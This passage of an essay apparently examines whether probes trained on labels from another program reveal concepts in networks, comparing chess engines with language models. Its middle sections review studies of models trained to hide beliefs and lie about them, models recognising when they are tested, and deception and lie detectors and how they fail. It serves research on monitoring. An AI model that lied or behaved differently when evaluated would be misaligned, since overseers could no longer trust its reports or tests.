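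Researchers studying toxicity mostly seem to use data sets that already come with labels. *PoolBench* (2026), a concept-detection benchmark, combines three such sources, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses the labels supplied with the ToxicChat data set. Nobody seems to have trained a probe on a toxicity classifier's scores and then compared the probe's output with human ratings.

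A probe trained on a classifier's labels would probably learn the classifier's shortcuts. If the classifier marks every text with a swear word as toxic, including jokes between friends, a probe scores better by detecting both swear words and hostility than by detecting hostility alone. *PoolBench* avoids some borderline cases by excluding hostile texts more strictly from its non-toxic examples, but this also makes the toxic and non-toxic examples easier to tell apart.

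### One language model decides what counts as high stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a way to detect conversations in which a chatbot's answer could lead to serious harm that took little compute. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write 8,000 messages in pairs, one with high stakes and one with low. GPT-4o then rated each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. They tested the probes on six collections of other texts, including medical reports and social media posts, which GPT-4o also labelled.

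The best probes ranked a high-stakes text above a low-stakes one about 92 percent of the time on the six collections, and more than 99 percent of the time on new texts from GPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues warn that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's own interpretation of "high-stakes" instead of a broader concept. They defend the labels with a check in which two people rated each text in a sample from every collection:

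| Collection | The two people agree | A person and GPT-4o agree |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reports | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Social media posts on mental health | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Prompts meant to elicit harmful answers (Aya) | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Average of all six | 77.6% | 86.7% |

People agreed with GPT-4o more often than with each other. This would be expected if their disagreements with GPT-4o were independent, since two raters who each agreed with it 86.7 percent of the time would agree with each other 0.867² + 0.133² = 77 percent of the time. If GPT-4o made systematic errors that both people noticed, they would agree with each other more often. For example, suppose GPT-4o were wrong about 10 percent of the texts and each person were independently right about 95 percent. Each person would agree with GPT-4o on 86 percent of the texts and with the other person on 90.5 percent.

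The check is therefore fairly good evidence against a large error that people would notice. But the raters were members of the research team, who had chosen the concept themselves, and they saw only texts to which GPT-4o had given a clear label.

The probes also reacted to individual words. A program that used only the set of words in a message identified high stakes in the training data with 88.9 percent accuracy. "Crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, while "minor" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. When someone asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", the probe classified the question as high-stakes, but it no longer did so when the word "emergency" was removed.

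### A language model checked against experts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that informed probes now running in Google's Gemini. The probes look for requests that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Security experts labelled the short attacks and a set of harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous break-in worked. The researchers also asked three Gemini models for a verdict on each request, so the results show what would have happened if a language model had written these labels:

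| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a short attack | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Flags an ordinary coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Flash wrongly flagged harmless questions about security almost 50 times as often as ordinary coding requests. A probe trained on its verdicts could raise its score by treating the topic of security as a sign of an attack. Pro makes a different trade-off from the other two, so a probe trained on its labels would learn a stricter definition of an attack.

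Even with expert labels, the simplest linear probe, trained on short requests, missed 13.7 percent of short attacks and 99.1 percent of attacks hidden in very long texts. Other probe designs missed only a few percent of the attacks in long texts. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in their data.

### Is the model lying?

A lie is usually defined as a false statement by someone who believes the opposite, so whether a model's statement should be labeled a lie depends on what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models whose beliefs they had tried to verify. In the simpler setting, they told a model to lie about trivia questions and kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral instruction. They also trained 13 models to hide something. One kind assumes that the user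 is female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

The models write out their reasoning before they answer. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where a model stated the hidden belief in its reasoning, such as that the user is female, but denied it in its answer. They also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the speaker's gender changes the spelling. The better of their two base models behaved according to its hidden belief about gender in 78 percent of these tasks.

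They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, for which guessing gives 0.50:

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

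The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer 75 percent of the time, so part of its failure comes from a badly placed cutoff. It also scored 0.50 on a model that was instructed, but not trained, to keep the gender secret. For this probe, the kind of lie therefore seems to matter more than whether it came from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in the same test, so training probably explains its drop.

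A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues say this score is partly an artefact, because they selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They call the underlying problem circular, because proving that a model lies already requires a way to detect lies.

Cooney and colleagues also checked labels from an earlier benchmark, which infers a lie when a model answers a question correctly in neutral settings but wrongly when the question sounds dangerous. A second language model disputed 13 percent of the labels for honest answers and 34 percent of those for lies. If the second model were always right, a perfect lie detector would score only (0.87 + 0.66)/2 = 0.77 on this benchmark. But the second model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the disputed labels affect earlier results.

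### Does the model know it is being tested?

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that models can tell tests from real use. They built a probe by averaging the differences in activations between 16 pairs of short texts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested whether the probe could separate real conversations from the prompts of an honesty test. In all six models, the best layer ranked more than 70 percent of the pairs correctly.

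The label comes from the prompt's source. Conversations and test questions also differ in topic and style, so the probe may respond to those differences. Heidari and colleagues showed that random directions didn't separate the prompts in the same way, but a direction for writing style might separate them.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, also judged whether each model's written output showed awareness of a test. It gave at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs a score of zero. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and these judgments stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model. The correlation can't be high when nearly all the judgments are the same, so a low value isn't strong evidence that the probe and GPT-5.4 disagree. For the model with the most nonzero scores (6.1 percent), even a probe that ranked all of those outputs above the rest would have a correlation of only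 about 0.41. For the model with the fewest (0.17 percent), the maximum is about 0.07.

Still, in four of the six models the correlation was no higher than for random directions. The probe and the judge also measure different things, because a model can represent that it is being tested without writing that it is. But adding the probe's direction to the activations made four of the models write about tests more often, so the direction has some influence on the output.

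### Cues that come with the label

In language models, as in chess, a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the style of the text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes with scores above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became unreliable when the texts changed. Probes retrained on texts in varied styles scored about 0.98 even on styles not included in their training. The original probes had probably relied in part on the style of their training texts.

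Length can also predict a label. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule that used only length did better than two probes in all 20 runs. But in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the probe scored 0.816 at recognising test prompts, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The paper concludes that its probe found meaningful features of test awareness, but these baselines rule out only length and special characters, not topic or wording.

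In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90 percent accuracy. When they removed the direction a probe had used and trained another, the new probe often succeeded too. They found between 20 and nearly 100 such directions, depending on the model. The models may spread one concept of deception over many directions, or many separate cues may each predict the label. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, just as we can't conclude that AlphaZero has a concept of king safety because a probe accurately predicts Stockfish's king-safety term.

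### Where chess is easier

Anyone can see in Stockfish's code that a space score of 0 may mean the program skipped the calculation. But McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether a situation is high-stakes and told it to use its "prior knowledge", so the actual criterion is somewhere in GPT-4o's weights. Researchers can ask the model for an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its verdict. They also can't divide the label into its exact components the way they can with Stockfish's threats term.

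A chess position also contains everything the engine needs to label it, but a text often lacks information that a labeller needs. Looking up a share price is routine for most users, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that it becomes high-stakes if the chatbot supplies prices for live trading. Two labellers can disagree about such a request because they imagine different circumstances.

Shared training data causes another problem, which AlphaZero largely avoids because it learned only from its own games and can't have copied a mistake from Stockfish. GPT-4o and Llama probably learned from many of the same web pages. If both have absorbed the same medical myth, a probe for true statements in Llama could match GPT-4o's labels on the myth, and the match would be mistaken for evidence that the probe works.

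Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate or share characteristics. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the scores of three labellers with equally large errors correlated at 0.77 would reduce the error variance by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were uncorrelated.

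Majority voting doesn't solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The 3.5 percent disagreement in the study of Laya could therefore understate the error rate, because it excludes every item on which both labellers made the same mistake.

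The greatest difference is that a deep search can correct a chess label, for example by showing that a queen is about to be captured, while nothing comparable can show that a language model intends to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, or it may just have learned to give wrong answers when it sees the name. A model that plays a dishonest character may just be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the clearly labelled examples needed to evaluate a deception detector.

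### Which lessons from chess carry over?

The most useful practice to carry over is testing probes against labels that didn't come from the program that labelled the training data. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) studies probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will lead to the right answer. For one of the two models it studies, GPT-4o mini labelled the training data and people labelled the test data. The two sources agreed on 90.9 to 94.8 percent of the test items, depending on the data set. Such a check takes little effort when answers are either right or wrong, but it has to be repeated for each kind of text because a labeller that does well on one can do badly on another. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, a strong language model was only 74.9 percent accurate at labelling whether answers fitted the documents they were supposed to use.

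Simple baselines are also useful for language models. A classifier that sees only a text's words, or only its length, serves the same purpose as a probe on the input in chess. Matched examples are often easier to write for text than for chess, since no rules make a sentence illegal. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used a language model to write pairs of examples with the same sentence structure, so that structure couldn't reveal the label. But it checked only some of the pairs, and the students who labelled examples found some of them quite subjective.

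In chess, researchers can read the labeller's formula and correct it with a search, but neither method carries over to language models. The nearest substitute is to build a model whose behaviour provides a known answer, as Cooney and colleagues tried to do for lies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does something similar for tests, using a model that produces a marker for probes to predict. The best of ten probes had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. One probe built from contrasting prompts scored 0.931 on a benchmark of reasoning problems but below chance on real conversations, so testing it only on the reasoning problems would have made it look excellent.

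## What does it mean for a network to contain a concept that another program defines?

When researchers say that a network contains king safety, with Stockfish's term as the label, they could be making any of five claims. In this table, a "variable" is any number that can be calculated from the activations in the same way for every position, such as a weighted sum. The claims run roughly from weakest to strongest:

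| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Computable: the activations determine the label | Two positions with different labels have identical activations |
| Readable: a simple probe can predict the label | Simple probes fail |
| Matching: a variable in the network agrees with the label, even in unusual positions | The two come apart in unusual positions |
| Used: the network relies on that variable to choose moves | Changing the variable doesn't change the moves as expected |
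| Fallible: the variable can be wrong about a position | Nothing would count as the variable being wrong |

A high probe score directly supports only the claim that the label is readable, and only for positions like those in the test.

### Why almost every layer passes the weakest test

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that calculating with data can't increase the information it holds about something else:

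information in a layer about the label ≤ information in the board about the label.

If a yes/no concept is true in half of all positions, someone who hasn't seen the board has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. The board determines the answer, so it contains 1 bit of information about the concept, and no layer can contain more. A layer contains less only if it gives the same activations to positions with different answers. AlphaZero's layers are larger than its input, so even before training they probably give different activations to nearly all boards.

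Arbitrary concepts pass this test too. Suppose someone numbers all legal chess positions in a fixed order and asks whether a position's number is even. Any layer whose activations differ for every position contains enough information to determine the answer. Saying that a concept can be computed from a layer is therefore informative only if the layer is narrow enough to lose information about the board, like the 32 activations in the middle of Pálsson and Björnsson's autoencoder.

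### What a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. In the standard theory, the encrypted messages hold a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a reader who may use only certain methods of prediction:

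usable information = uncertainty without the activations − uncertainty with them.

Uncertainty here is the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any permitted method achieves. If the best method without the activations gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 every time, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best method with the activations gives it 0.9 every time, the uncertainty falls to 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits.

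For a chess example, let *k* be 1 if White's king is on the kingside and −1 if it is on the queenside, and let *m* be the same for Black's king. The concept is whether the kings are on opposite wings, which is true when *k* × *m* is −1. If all four combinations are equally common, these are the bits that three readers can use:

| What the layer holds | Weighted sums only | Weighted sums and products | Unlimited |
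|---|---|---|---|
| *k* and *m* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *k*, *m* and *k* × *m* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An encrypted copy of the board | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A network that computes *k* × *m* raises the usable information for the most limited reader from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because the computation makes existing information easier to use without creating any. The two descriptions differ only in wording, since the inequality still holds for the unlimited reader.

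With this change the claim is no longer empty, but whether a layer contains the concept now depends on the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" for this reason. A layer that holds only *k* and *m* contains the concept only for a reader that can multiply.

The choice of probe needn't be arbitrary. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) treats probes as stand-ins for the later part of the network, which also takes the activations as input. On this view, a good probe has abilities similar to those of the later layers. The linear probes used on AlphaZero are only a rough fit. They combine all 64 squares at once, while the network's next layer combines only neighbouring squares. They also can't multiply activations together, which several layers can do approximately.

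### Adding use and error

Harding developed three criteria for representation in language models, but they apply to any network. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as building blocks of a theory rather than a strict definition.

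A successful probe is enough to show that a network's activations contain information about a property. To show that the network uses this information, Harding requires a change to the activations that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property but barely affects what probes can detect about other properties. If the network then does worse in the expected way, it was using the information. For example, suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 percent probability and "are" at 1 percent. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular shifts both to 50 percent, that would count as evidence of use. A shift to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were" wouldn't count, even if the model's answers got worse, because the model would still favor the singular verb.

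For king safety, the equivalent result would be that the network stops preferring moves that shelter its king. If it began to leave its rooks undefended instead, the change would probably have damaged something else.

To test for error, researchers start from positions where the network fails. Suppose it allows a mating attack while the probe indicates that its king is safe. They change the activations until the probe indicates the correct level of danger, again without changing other properties. If the network now defends, it had misrepresented its king's safety. This differs from having no information about the king, because correcting a variable that later layers don't use wouldn't help.

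Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs in the definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the requirements of information and use but drops the possibility of error. His example is a driver whose map of Toronto is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. If the driver stays on the highways, the map works as well as a perfect one. Similarly, a network's king-safety variable might be accurate only for castled kings, and if the network nearly always castles, its results would hardly suffer. Someone can also use an accurate map badly, and a network might compute king safety accurately and still attack when it should defend. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the misrepresentation requirement redundant for its purposes.

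Yetman's examples show that good or bad results aren't reliable evidence of whether a representation is accurate. But the examples also depend on a standard of accuracy, since nobody could call most of the map wrong without knowing what it is a map of. For engine labels, that standard is in question.

He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help explain any trip through the city, and a king-safety variable should likewise help explain defensive moves, sacrifices and castling choices. A study that finds an effect only in tactical puzzles would then be weaker evidence that the network represents king safety.

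*Readout Representation* (2025) defines representation much more permissively, as the information that can be read out of the activations, whatever caused them. Under this definition, a successful probe is nearly all the evidence one needs. The definition is convenient for comparing layers, but it does not distinguish information that affects the network's moves from information that no later layer uses.

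### A network that counts pieces near the king

Suppose a network has a variable that counts enemy pieces within two squares of the king. In ordinary games, the count has a correlation of 0.85 with Stockfish's king-safety penalty, so a probe that reads the count can predict the penalty fairly well, with an r² of 0.72. But the count and the penalty don't match in some positions. For example, Black's king might be on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, with a white queen on d4, a white bishop on b2 and nothing else on the diagonal up to g7. White threatens mate by capturing on g7 unless another black piece guards that square, but the count is 0 because no white piece is within two squares of the king.

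The variable is badly wrong about this position if it represents danger, but correct if it represents the number of nearby pieces. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, call this the disjunction problem and trace it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that normally responds to dogs might also respond to a horse in bad light. It could represent dogs and be mistaken, or it could represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and be correct, and we can't tell which from correlation.

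An influential answer is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what evolution or learning selected it to do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports an argument that training can give a network's states such functions. If training kept the count because it helped the network avoid attacks, then the count represents danger and is wrong in the queen-and-bishop position. But counting nearby pieces and detecting danger may nearly always have gone together in the training games, so we could equally well say that training kept the count because it helped to count nearby pieces.

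Researchers could learn more by raising the variable in the queen-and-bishop position. If the network then guards g7, its later layers use the variable as a sign of danger. If those layers instead combine it with separate information about distant attackers, it is more plausibly just a count. Harding accepts that when researchers can't change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

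### A network that disagrees with Stockfish in mid-exchange

A variable in the network could match Stockfish's total score in quiet positions but differ from it when a player is about to recapture, as in the AlphaZero study's largest errors. If the player is about to win back a queen, the label is about −8 pawns, while the variable is close to 0.

The variable doesn't match the label, so the network doesn't contain Stockfish's total score in that sense. But the disagreement is evidence that the network contains what the score is meant to estimate, which is who stands better. In the test for error, a researcher who took Stockfish's score as the truth would change the variable to −8, and the network would then evaluate a level position as lost. Changing the variable towards the result of a deep search would hardly affect the evaluation.

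Harding's test requires the property's true label, but an engine-defined label is true by definition only if the property is "what this version of Stockfish outputs". If the property is which side stands better, researchers need a standard from outside the engine. Without one, they will mark the network wrong in some positions where it is right.

### Two engines that disagree

Suppose the king-safety terms of two engines, *A* and *B*, correlate at only 0.4, so each explains 16 percent of the other's variance. Suppose also that probes on the same layer of a network predict each term with an r² of 0.7. Which engine's king safety does the network contain?

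It might contain neither. If both terms have a variance of 1 and the layer holds only their average, that average has a correlation with each term of

√((1 + 0.4)/2) = √0.7 ≈ 0.84,

so each probe gets an r² of 0.7. At the other extreme, the layer might hold the attackers and the pawn shelter separately, in which case each probe could assemble its own engine's formula from them.

A third probe, for the difference *A* − *B*, can distinguish these cases. If the layer holds only the average of *A* and *B*, this probe gets an r² of 0, because the average is uncorrelated with the difference. If the layer holds the inputs to both formulas, the r² should be well above 0.

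If containing a term only means that a probe can read it from a layer, the network contains both engines' king-safety terms equally well, even in positions where one engine rates the king as safe and the other as exposed. This is possible because a layer can hold the information needed to calculate two conflicting ratings. But the network's own assessment of the king, if it has one, can't match both. An r² of 0 when probing for the difference between the two terms would be more interesting than a higher score for either engine, because it would suggest that the network represents what the terms share but not what is peculiar to either formula.

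### From a good probe to possession of a concept

The argument from a successful probe to the claim that a network has the concept of king safety needs five premises:

1. The probe predicts Stockfish's king-safety term on new positions.
2. It succeeds because the network has a variable for the term, and the probe doesn't construct one itself.
3. The variable represents king safety and not something that usually accompanies it.
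4. The network uses the variable to choose moves.
5. Stockfish's term captures what players mean by king safety.

A probe that scores well on new positions from the collection of games used to train it may still fail on unusual positions, such as one with a king in the middle of the board and both queens still in play, because the collection contains few of them. Engine labels make this easy to check, since Stockfish can label positions from composed problems or randomly generated games as quickly as positions from human games.

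Even a linear probe can construct a variable that the network itself may not use. Suppose a layer holds the total evaluation in one activation and material in another, and the total is material plus king safety. A probe that subtracts material from the total gets an r² of 1 for king safety, although the later layers might use only the total. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a similar case, a simple circuit with four yes/no inputs. The circuit directly computes whether the first two inputs are equal and what the final answer is. It never computes whether the last two inputs are equal, but an observer can recover this by comparing the two results.

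Intervening on the network can show whether it uses the variable a probe reads. In the chess example, changing only the material activation changes the probe's reading of king safety but not the network's moves, so the network doesn't rely on the probe's variable. Geiger and colleagues generalise this test. A program describes what a network computes if changing one of the program's variables always has the same result as making the corresponding change to the network. They warn that loose rules about which changes correspond can allow too many claims about what the network represents.

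A variable in the network that seems to represent king safety may instead track something that often accompanies it, such as the number of pieces near the king. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers dealt with this problem in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, where they found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks could respond in the same way, so the researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the feature's strongest activations. For king safety, researchers would check that the variable is high only when the king is in danger and stays low when harmless pieces stand nearby. Such checks can rule out the alternatives that researchers think of testing, but no finite set of positions can rule out all of them.

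A probe's accuracy is weak evidence that a network uses a concept, as retraining Stockfish's network without certain concepts showed. If a label is much easier to read from AlphaZero after training than before, AlphaZero plausibly uses the concept, because it learned only from trying to win and was unlikely to develop an elaborate variable that its moves never depended on. But a large network can also produce readable by-products while computing something else, so only an intervention can show that its moves depend on a particular variable.

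Stockfish's programmers tuned its king-safety term to win games, not to match players' judgement. Two grandmasters can both have the concept of king safety and still rank the same ten kings in different orders. A network might therefore have the concept too if it disagrees with masters no more than they disagree with each other. Checking this would require several masters to rate the same positions, and Stockfish's scores can't substitute for those ratings.

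If one of these premises fails, the others can still support a weaker claim. For example, the first three would show that the network has a variable for Stockfish's term, even if the network never used that variable and no player would call the term king safety.

### Is agreement evidence that a concept is natural to chess?

If a concept that programmers wrote into Stockfish also appears in AlphaZero, which learned only from its own games, perhaps the game itself leads any strong player to that concept. McGrath and colleagues argue that because human concepts were found in AlphaZero, they can probably be found in other networks. In a short forum post, Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connects the results with the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems tend to learn the same high-level concepts. He adds that this isn't very surprising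 in a game as simple as chess.

Stockfish's terms aren't independent evidence of what humans find natural, though, because its programmers took king safety and mobility from human chess. The AlphaZero researchers then looked for those terms in positions from human games. A defender can reply that humans also learned these ideas by playing chess, so a common origin in the game is what the argument claims. That is a good reply about the terms, but it doesn't address the choice of positions. Human players castle early and avoid some kinds of chaotic positions, so two measures that agree in human games could disagree in games that networks play against each other.

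How much the agreement proves also depends on how often a probe succeeds on arbitrary formulas. Suppose a probe reaches an r² of 0.7 for nine in ten natural concepts. If it also does so for six in ten arbitrary formulas of similar complexity, a success raises the probability that a concept is natural from 50 to 60 percent. If it does so for only one in ten, the probability rises to 90 percent. Researchers could estimate this rate by probing for formulas that combine the ingredients of Stockfish's king-safety term in ways no player would find meaningful.

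Landau and Keren criticise a similar argument about large AI models. Networks with different designs and training data seem to represent the similarities between inputs in increasingly similar ways. Supporters of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" infer that the networks are all approaching the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence fits a weaker explanation, that the models develop similar useful structures, and that it doesn't determine what those structures represent. They also cite a 2026 study in which many of the similarities disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

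AlphaZero and Stockfish could agree because both respond to the same convenient cue, such as the number of pieces near the king. The evidence that they have converged on the same concept is strongest for material, because fitting piece values to AlphaZero's evaluations gives the familiar values. It is weaker for king safety, because Stockfish's own two evaluations differ on it.
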